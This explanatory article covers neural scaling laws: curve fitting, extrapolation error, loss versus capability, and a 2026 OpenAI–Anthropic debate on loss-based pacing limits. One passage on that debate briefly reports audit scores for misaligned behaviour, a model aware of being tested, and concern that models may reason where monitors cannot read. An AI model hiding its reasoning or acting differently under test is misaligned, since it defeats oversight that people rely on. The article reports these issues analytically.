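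Continued exponential progress would require keeping only a small fraction of the examples, but *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) later showed that methods that rank examples by a score break down when they keep so few. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that the best image-and-text data lose value as training repeats them, so the ideal filter becomes less strict as computation increases. Data selection has clear practical benefits, but these results give no reason to expect a long exponential curve for large models.

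When data selection improves, a forecaster sees the loss curve suddenly steepen. How long the steeper stretch lasts depends on how much good unused data remains, which the forecaster can't tell from the curve.

### Changes of method

A new architecture, optimizer or data filter starts a new curve. Both assumptions may hold before and after the change, but with different constants. Bryant and Liu say that each fit of their formula applies to one family of architectures, one data source and one training recipe, and that anyone who changes these should fit it again.

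Fitting one line across a change of method can produce a convincing but false exponent. Suppose that error falls as n^(−0.3), and that a new method halves it at every n. A developer measures the old method at n = 100 and the new one at n = 10,000. On a log-log plot, the line through the two points implies that error falls as n^(−0.45). Extended to n = 1,000,000, the line predicts half the error that the new method will actually have. The prediction would be right only if another invention halved the error again during that hundredfold increase.

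The change of method would show up as a step in an otherwise straight line if there were many measurements. When each method has only one or two, nobody can see the change unless the developer has recorded which method produced each point.

A method can also change the exponent. The choice of optimizer may do this when a model learns skills one after another. Small experiments can then favour the method that does worse at larger n. If the old method's error is 100 × n^(−0.3) and the new one's is 200 × n^(−0.5), the old method is better at n = 10, with an error of 50 compared with 63. The curves cross at n = 32. By n = 10,000, the new method's error is 2.0 and the old method's is 6.3.

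## Fitting a training curve and extending it

Before paying for a large training run, a developer usually trains a series of smaller models, fits a curve to their losses and reads off the predicted loss at the larger size. In two tests published in 2026, such forecasts came within 1% of the true loss for runs that used about 100 and 300 times as much computation as those in the fit. But curves that are almost the same over the measured range can differ widely beyond it, so a good fit alone doesn't show how far beyond the data its forecasts stay accurate.

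### From small runs to a forecast

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the quantity on the horizontal axis, such as computation, and train models of increasing size by one consistent recipe. If the learning rate suits the small models better than the large ones, the curve will include that mistake.
2. Estimate the floor, the coefficient and the exponent together. A forecaster who settles on a floor first passes any error in it on to the exponent.
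3. Leave the largest runs out of the fit and check whether it predicts them.
4. Report an interval as well as a single number.

The usual method for the second step comes from the Chinchilla runs of 2022, and *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes it in detail. It compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The penalty for a gap grows with the square of the gap up to about 0.1%, and only in proportion to the gap beyond that, so a few bad runs can't dominate the fit. A computer then adjusts the constants from a starting guess until no small change improves the fit. Because the result can depend on the guess, the original method tries 4,500 starting points and keeps the best fit.

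The third step should hold out the largest runs, because predicting randomly chosen runs mostly tests how well the curve fills gaps between known points. Bryant and Liu hold out roughly the tenth of runs that used the most computation. They don't split runs with the same amount of computation between fitting and testing, because the fitted runs could then indicate the results of the held-out ones.

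Forecasters often use the bootstrap to put an interval around a forecast. They draw runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the original set contained, then refit the curve. The spread of forecasts over hundreds of such refits shows how much the result depends on which runs happened to be in the set. The spread doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

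Forecast intervals should widen the further the curve is extended. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that the effect of an uncertain exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. An error of 0.02 in the exponent changes the predicted excess loss by about 5% after a tenfold extension, 12% after a 300-fold extension and 32% after a millionfold extension. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this.

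### Two curves that agree until they don't

Suppose that a developer has measured error between a thousand and a million examples, and that two formulas are candidates:

No floor: n^(−0.10)

Floor of 0.1: 0.1 + 1.065 × n^(−0.141)

| Examples n | No floor | Floor of 0.1 | Second compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.502 | +0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.357 | 0.349 | −2.2% |
| 1 million | 0.251 | 0.252 | +0.3% |
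| 100 million | 0.158 | 0.179 | +13% |
| 10 billion | 0.100 | 0.141 | +41% |
| 1 trillion | 0.063 | 0.122 | +93% |

Within the measured range, the curves never differ by more than about 2.2%. At a trillion examples, they differ by a factor of nearly two, and the second curve is already close to its floor. The floor and the exponent are hard to estimate separately because, over a limited range, a higher floor with a steeper exponent can produce nearly the same curve as a lower floor with a flatter exponent.

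The developer could tell the curves apart with more precise measurements or a longer range. Suppose the second curve is the true one, and the developer measures the error at seven sizes, each about 3.2 times the last. The best-fitting power law without a floor is within 1.4% of the true curve at every one of these sizes. If each measurement has a random error of 1%, the evidence for the bend is about 2.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The table shows how this number changes with the noise, and with four more sizes that extend the range to 100 million.

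| Random error in each run | 7 runs, up to 1 million | 11 runs, up to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 standard errors | 2.9 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.5% | 4.9 | 17 |

With 3% noise, it would take more than ninety runs inside the original range to separate the curves by three standard errors, whereas four runs beyond that range almost do so. Extending the range helps far more here than repeating runs within it, although the runs beyond it also take more compute. Even a single held-out run at 300 million examples would be informative, since the curves differ by 18% there.

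Real small-scale experiments have the same difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares several independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data, and small-scale fits successfully predicted losses about one order of magnitude beyond it. Much further out, the forecasts depended mainly on the fits' estimates of the floor, which varied widely. The paper therefore warns against choosing between two models by extending both curves and picking the model with the lower curve.

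### Model size and data together

A developer who is planning a run has to choose both the number of parameters, N, and the amount of text, D. The standard formula from the Chinchilla runs covers both, with F as the floor:

L = F + A/N^α + B/D^β

The computation C is roughly proportional to N × D, so for a fixed budget a larger model means less text. The best split follows in three steps:

1. Raising N by 1% lowers the size term by about α% of its value. Lowering D by 1% raises the data term by about β% of its value.
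2. At the best split these changes cancel, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
3. Combining this with C ∝ N × D makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink at the same rate:

excess loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

As in Kaplan and colleagues' fits, the doublings of the two inputs add up to the doublings of computation, so the exponent for computation is smaller than either α or β.

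The Chinchilla team fitted this formula to more than 400 runs, and many later forecasts relied on the result. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues didn't have the team's data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) they recovered 245 of the runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula.

| | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
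|---|---|---|
| Floor F | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for text, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for computation, αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Computation needed to halve the excess | 88 times | 49 times |
| Best amount of text per parameter | about 70 tokens | about 20 tokens |

The last row had been puzzling because the team had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with its two other methods. The mismatch arose because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller values made it stop before finding the best fit. The same mistake made the intervals far too narrow. The team reported that the best model size grows as C to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 runs, and their own 80% interval was roughly fifty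 times wider.

In 2026, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* used another method to recover 115 points from the original graphs and found an interval more than forty times wider than the reported one. The central estimate was about 0.50, which still supports the main advice to increase model size and text in equal proportion. The paper also found that a common shortcut, starting every bootstrap refit from the constants already found, reproduces the narrow interval. The constants barely move from that starting point, so the forecast looks far more certain than it is.

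The two fits also show that curves can agree within the range of the data and disagree beyond it. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both predict a loss of 2.53. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original predicts 1.79, which is below the refit's floor and so, according to the refit, unreachable with any amount of computation.

### How many curves fit the same runs

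Besiroglu and colleagues corrected a mistake, but some of the ambiguity remains even with careful fitting. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted curves to four published series of language-model runs, using a version of the standard method with 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the curves' predictions at 300 times the computation of the largest run. Depending on the series, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation they predicted was needed to reach a given loss.

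Part of that range came from poor optimisation. The standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, and on the runs for Meta's Llama 3 a coarser set of starting points did better than a finer one. To separate the two causes, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that divides the possible constants into regions and discards a region only after proving that it can't contain a better fit. On artificial data, they found two curves that disagreed by a factor of about 75, even though both had fitting errors within 1% of the minimum. For the full two-resource formula, the search was too slow to give proven limits at such small margins, so it isn't known how much the range for the real runs would narrow with better optimisation.

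These factors correspond to small differences in loss. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about twice its computation to lower its loss by 1%. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need eight times its computation, because its loss is closer to the floor. At that size, a 14-fold difference in computation changes the loss by only 1.2%, and a 146-fold difference changes it by 1.9%. A forecast of loss can therefore be very accurate but of little use to somebody deciding how much computation to buy.

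### Predictions of large runs

The clearest recent test is Delphi, a series of models from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. The team recorded its forecast before the largest run had finished, so it could not adjust the formula afterwards. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computation than the run itself. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, an error of that size in the loss corresponds to a change of roughly 11% in computation.

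*Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the two-resource formula to models of particle collisions rather than language models, using 136 combinations of model size and computation. It then predicted the losses of five later models, the largest of which used 113 times as much computation as any in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%.

Both teams controlled their training setups closely. In Delphi, a fixed rule set the learning rate for each length of training, and the particle-physics team tried several learning rates for each combination and kept the best. Forecasts from less uniform or more unusual sets of runs have done worse. Bryant and Liu tested the standard formula on the runs that used the most compute in five published sets of language models, and its typical error ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. Their own formula had errors of 0.5% to 6.3%. These held-out runs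 were much closer to the fitted ones than Delphi's largest model was, so the error doesn't depend only on how far the curve is extended.

The choice of small runs matters too, because the formula can affect accuracy much more when the runs cover few combinations of model size and amount of text. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard formula with one that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power. Fitted to the full set of runs from the Farseer project, the two formulas had similar errors on the most distant runs, 2.5% and 2.3%. Fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid of sizes and amounts of text, the standard formula had an error of 9.8%, compared with 1.6% for the other.

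Published successes probably make the method look more reliable than it is, since a team whose forecast failed may never write it up. Recording a forecast in advance, as Marin did, avoids part of this problem, but few such forecasts exist.

### Learning curves that go the wrong way

Every formula so far assumes that more data helps and that its benefit steadily shrinks. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested both assumptions for 24 standard machine-learning methods on 72 curated tabular datasets. They trained each method 25 times at every training size, on different selections of the data, and counted only statistically significant violations. About 14% of the curves broke at least one assumption. The figure was only about 8% in an earlier version of this learning-curve database, which had a quarter as many training sizes, so measuring at too few sizes can hide violations.

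In about 7% of cases, the error rose and had not recovered by the last measurement. In about 4%, it rose to a peak and then fell again. The rate was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine, an older classification method. Standardising the inputs, so that each has the same average and spread, largely fixed the problem for neural networks, but rescaling did little for most other methods. When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor, the fit's typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves that sometimes rose than on those that always fell.

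Large language models differ from these methods in both data and tuning, so the 14% doesn't apply to them. But developers measure language models at far fewer sizes, and would miss a bump between two of those sizes. Yan and colleagues also note that when people use early results to choose a method, extending fitted curves often does no better than picking whichever method performs best at the last measured point.

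### Backtests of industrial curves

Cost curves have a longer record. A forecaster can test a formula by fitting it to the data up to some past year and comparing its predictions with what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for six formulas and 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and a simple exponential decline over time was close behind. The test favored Wright's law somewhat by supplying the true later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

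A formula that combined production and time fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. With so little data, its extra constant mostly fitted noise.

Even the good forecasts quickly became less precise further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used the time trend in solar data up to 2009 to predict that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, so the expected error grew from a factor of two to a factor of about five. They note that these ranges are typical errors, not confidence limits.

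Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. In their model, each year's cost changes in proportion to the growth in experience, plus a random shock that stays in the cost from then on. If experience grows steadily, and the forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is approximately:

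1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, and the factor 1.37 allows for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. The first term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot remove. The second comes from uncertainty in the slope, and it shrinks with a longer record. For solar panels, σ was 0.145 and there were 40 past changes. The model then predicts that ten more years of steady growth will cut the price to about 30% of its starting value, with a 95% interval from 9% to 97%.

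Lafond and colleagues backtested the method on 51 technologies, mostly giving it only six years of data at a time, and the errors were about as large as the formula predicts. The backtest therefore supports the width of the intervals more than it supports any single forecast.

Training curves can be much more precise than industrial cost curves because each run is a separate experiment. A bad run at one size doesn't affect the larger runs, whereas a shock to the price of silicon can shift the cost of solar panels for years. A laboratory can also keep its recipe fixed, unlike an industry. The errors of less than 1% for Delphi and the particle-physics models apply to one recipe, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about a whole field's progress over several years.

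### What a derivation adds to a good fit

A derivation can help choose the formula. The standard formula adds the size and data terms. In Zou and colleagues' theory of learning frontiers, only the scarcest resource limits the loss, so the excess loss would be the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. Both versions give the same exponent for computation, αβ/(α+β). But if they agree whenever one resource is plentiful, the sum predicts about twice as much excess loss at the best split of computation between size and data. A developer can test this with a few runs near that split. The formula in *Skaling* includes both versions as extreme cases, so its extra constant has a purpose beyond improving the fit.

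Weaker theory can help as well. Bryant and Liu chose their formula partly so that it behaves sensibly at the extremes. This requirement did not constrain the exponents, which they still had to fit, but their forecasts of held-out runs were usually better.

Theory has been much less help with the constants. Choosing between the two curves in the worked example requires distinguishing an exponent of 0.10 from one of 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues' calculation from the statistics of text, the best so far for language, gave a range of 0.116 to 0.166 for Wikipedia articles, which is wider than that gap. Their range for simple stories was about half as wide and might have been narrow enough. The floor is even harder to determine, since none of these derivations calculates it, and the two Chinchilla fits differ by 0.12 in their estimates of it.

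Accurate forecasts don't confirm a derivation either. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a scaling law can summarise results without giving a complete causal mechanism. Marin predicted the result of its largest run with a fitted curve and a consistent recipe, but that result is equally consistent with several incompatible theories of the exponent.

A derivation is more useful for deciding when to stop trusting the fitted line. If the power law holds because of a steady supply of new text, a developer can track how much of the training set is repeated and widen the forecast's interval when that share rises, before any change appears in the loss. The developer can't tell from the derivation how much repetition is too much, and still has to find out by training models on repeated text and measuring the results.

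## From lower loss to greater capability

The derivations and fits so far concern prediction error, which for a language model means its loss on held-out text. Most people who want a forecast care more about what the next model will be able to do, such as fix a program or prove a theorem. Predicting this requires a second function that maps loss to success on a task, and none of the derivations provides one.

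Write C for training computation, L for loss and S for the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The scaling law gives L as a function of C. How fast success rises depends on both functions:

dS/d(ln C) = dS/dL × dL/d(ln C)

Along a power law, the amount that loss falls with each tenfold increase in computation changes slowly. The effect of a small drop in loss on task success can be close to zero at one loss and large at another. Success may therefore barely change over several orders of magnitude of computation and then rise quickly, even though the loss curve has no bend.

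### Why success can come late

Suppose a task takes k steps, any mistake ruins it, and the model makes a mistake at each step independently with probability ε. The model succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, which is close to e^(−kε) when ε is small. Each row of the table halves ε. If ε follows a power law in computation, each row needs a fixed multiple of the previous row's computation, such as 8 times if the exponent is 1/3.

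| Mistakes per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | practically zero |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 0.63% | 94% | 53% |
| 0.31% | 97% | 73% |

Halving ε raises the success rate to roughly its square root, so 8% becomes 28%, and 28% becomes 53%. Both columns trace an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation, and the curve is steepest when success is near 37%. The rise is equally steep for the longer task but comes later, because reaching the same success rate requires a tenth of the error per step, which takes 1,000 times the computation if the exponent is 1/3. Someone who tested only the first three models on the long task would have seen them fail almost every time.

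The assumption that every mistake is fatal is pessimistic. A model can finish a long task with a much higher ε if it notices and repairs its mistakes, which later training can teach it to do.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, most of which has no bearing on any given task. If 0.1% of the tokens in the test text require algebra, cutting the loss on those tokens from 2 nats to 1 lowers the average by only 0.001 nats. With an average loss of about 2 nats, that is a change of 0.05%, a quarter of the error in Marin's very accurate forecast for Delphi. A large gain in algebra could therefore change the average loss too little to notice.

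On multiple-choice exams, a model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. Its log loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it picks the wrong option. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change too.

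Loss can still be a good guide to capability when the rest of the training recipe stays the same. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models that shared an architecture and a source of text but differed in size and amount of training. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. A forecaster can learn little about where such a threshold is from models that haven't reached it.

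### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord asks why anyone would pay for larger models if the exponents are as small as Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, an exponent of 0.05 means that the computation needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The data needed grows as about the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Methods that computer scientists regard as practical rarely involve powers above 3. Ord argues that better algorithms don't change this, because they only divide the computation needed by a constant, about 3 per year by the estimate he uses.

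He makes the same point about scores. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a straight line against the logarithm of computation. Each further gain of ten points therefore multiplies the computation by the same factor. (The line can't continue for ever, since accuracy stops at 100%. The middle of an S-shaped curve looks straight on this kind of graph.)

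The 20th power depends on measuring accuracy as one divided by total loss. If accuracy is one divided by excess loss, computation grows as the 5.6th power on the refitted Chinchilla curve. Neither is a natural measure of usefulness. Cutting a model's mistakes per step to an eighth can raise its success rate on a 100-step task from 0.6% to 53%, and someone might pay nothing for the model before that improvement and a great deal after it.

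Equal reductions in loss therefore need not bring equal gains in usefulness, and Ord accepts this. He concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable returns on technical measures, while real-world effects may scale much better. By his figures, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, each increase would cut the loss by only about 19%, yet users saw an obvious improvement both times. Developers could also spend thousands of times more than any earlier experiment had cost, and the possible rewards were large enough to justify the expense.

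This reply justifies the investment only if value rises steeply over the range of loss that the investment would cover. In the table, the last halving of mistakes raises success on the 10-step task from 94% to 97%, which may be worth very little to a customer whose tasks are all that short. Ord's argument is sound about the cost of lowering the loss, but the power law contains no evidence about tasks, so an optimist has to provide it separately.

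### Predicting benchmark scores

Researchers usually forecast a benchmark score in two stages. They first fit a curve that predicts loss from computation, then a second curve, often S-shaped, that predicts the score from loss. To forecast a large model's score, they predict its loss with the first curve and put that loss into the second.

A small error in predicting the loss can become a larger error in predicting the score. Suppose that success rises from 10% to 90% along a logistic curve as the loss falls by 0.1. At the midpoint, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by about 11 percentage points. If the loss is around 2, that error is only half a percent, which would be a good forecast of loss. Where the curve has already reached 90%, the same error shifts the score by about 4 points.

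Researchers can skip the intermediate step and fit the score directly to computation. In tests on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, the direct method extrapolated better than the two-stage one. It still needs small models that score above chance, because chance-level scores can't be used to predict when scores will start to rise.

Scores on many benchmarks don't follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved up and down, got worse as the loss fell, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to fit. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern.

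The 39% is not a success rate for forecasts of the largest models. Many of the tasks were hard for the small models in the data, and a noisy test with few questions can hide a trend. But a developer can't assume that a benchmark is predictable before seeing results from several model sizes, and those results wouldn't show a sudden jump above the largest size tested. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the noise, but the average doesn't forecast any one ability.

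### OpenAI's case for loss as a measure of intelligence

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how closely capability follows loss. Both wanted a way to slow AI development until researchers could better understand and monitor the models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's loss figures and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss.

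The figures are log-perplexities, measured in nats. Log-perplexity is another name for average log loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). OpenAI measures this loss on its private code, which the models can't have memorised from public sources. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes about that model, quotes OpenAI staff calling this code their best held-out data and joking that a model is its loss on that code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the figures are per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

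Pachocki starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that gives the right token a higher probability can store the same text in fewer bits. Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 shrinks a million tokens of code from about 179 kilobytes to about 137. He thinks most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, a general improvement in compression should support many abilities at once.

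The measure also has practical advantages, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the exchange. It gives one number for broad ability and doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It might also signal abilities that nobody has tested yet. Developers can calculate it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may make a model dangerous. Raschka notes that log-perplexity doesn't measure success on tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks the performance users perceive.

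Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. This is a riskier claim than saying that lower loss brings greater ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and those matches don't determine which abilities come next.

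*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself named: laboratories are hard to compare, the number is far removed from tests that could guide decisions, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the floor below which loss cannot fall. Because the floor is unknown, the same line on OpenAI's graph could represent a major advance or a modest one. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to the target of about 0.69 would remove 44% of the loss above the floor, but if it were 0.30, only 15%.

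### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the loss of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

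His main evidence is a comparison of loss with a capability index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats success on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty, so index scores can keep rising after scores on an easy benchmark have reached their ceiling. Anthropic uses its own version with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation behind the index. The table gives figures that 机器之心 reports from the two companies' charts.

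| Model | Loss, on its own company's scale | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
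| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss changed by no more than 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. The gain is nearly half of the 49-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

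The two loss columns can't be put on one scale. It would be wrong to conclude from 0.225 and 0.761 that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Tokens alone can create a gap. Suppose that two models have the same total loss of 1,000 nats on a document. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800 longer ones, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but some text is also easier to predict than other text. Even one company's series may have the problem, since OpenAI changed its method of dividing text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for it. (The index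 scores have a flaw of their own, because Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.)

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. Customers don't buy low loss, and 机器之心 lists several changes that would raise it without weakening the finished model, such as a different learning rate schedule or a training objective other than predicting the next token. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, but think it may be unclear whether some subtler changes count as cheating. To make a product score badly on a capability index, by contrast, a developer would have to make the product worse or lie.

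The third objection concerns safety. If a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would have a reason to put smaller models through more reinforcement learning, where any badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. Anthropic compared four of its models that went through later training together. Their average scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a better pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this can happen but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

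### Two inputs to capability

The table also contains evidence for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were not trained to reason at length as o1 and o3 were, so they are a fairer pair to compare than GPT-4.5 and o3. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* also found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well on benchmarks as expected from the trend in pretraining computation. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. This fits the comparison, because better pretraining raises the starting point and later training determines how far above it the model ends up.

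Loss may also be a better guide to capability than computation is. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, often much less, because better algorithms have reduced the computation needed. A forecaster who knew only how much computation was used in training would have missed that progress, but it shows in the loss.

The gain in ability that comes with a given fall in loss is not constant, though. A fall of 0.01 in loss came with a gain of about 10 points on the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, but about 6 between Fable 5.2 and the November model. Anthropic's August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), but growth in the index has not sped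 up as much.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two inputs. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each of 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He corrected for differences in how the models divide text and tested them on material newer than their training data. He then fitted the reasoning models' scores on the public capability index as a linear function of loss and release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation.

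At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points per year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points per year overall, so about 52% of that pace would remain if the loss stopped falling. Ivanov concludes that this could at most halve the speed of progress if the result also holds for the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain.

The study also helps address a doubt about OpenAI's graph. Recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov got much the same result from code, web text and a mixture of other material. That weakens the objection for downloadable models, but it isn't a check on OpenAI's private test set, which Mowshowitz notes is small.

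The 52% figure describes how fast models improved while developers were also free to work on pretraining. Under a cap, developers might put more effort into later training and improve models faster at a fixed loss, or they might run out of improvements that the existing pretrained models can support. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The data on nineteen models can't show whether they are right, because none of the developers was working under a cap.

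## From power laws in inputs to trends over time

People who forecast AI usually want to know what models will be able to do by a certain date. A power law relates capability to computation, data or research rather than to time, so anyone who extends a trend over time is also assuming something about how fast those inputs will grow.

### Growth in inputs and growth in capability

Let C be the amount of an input and A the capability it produces, and suppose that A is proportional to C^κ. If the input grows exponentially, as C = e^(gt), then capability also grows exponentially, as e^(κgt), and doubles every ln 2/(κg) years. If the input grows by the same amount each year, as C = 1 + ht, then capability grows as a power of time, (1 + ht)^κ. On a graph of log capability against time, the first trend is a straight line and the second keeps flattening.

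The table uses κ = 0.5. In every row, the input quadruples in the first year.

| Capability after (years) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input quadruples every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Input rises by the same amount every year | 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Input quadruples until year 3, then grows 1.5-fold a year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9.8 | 12 |

In the bottom row, the doubling time rises from one year to about 3.4 years, even though the power law is unchanged. A forecaster could not have predicted this from the first three years of capability data alone.

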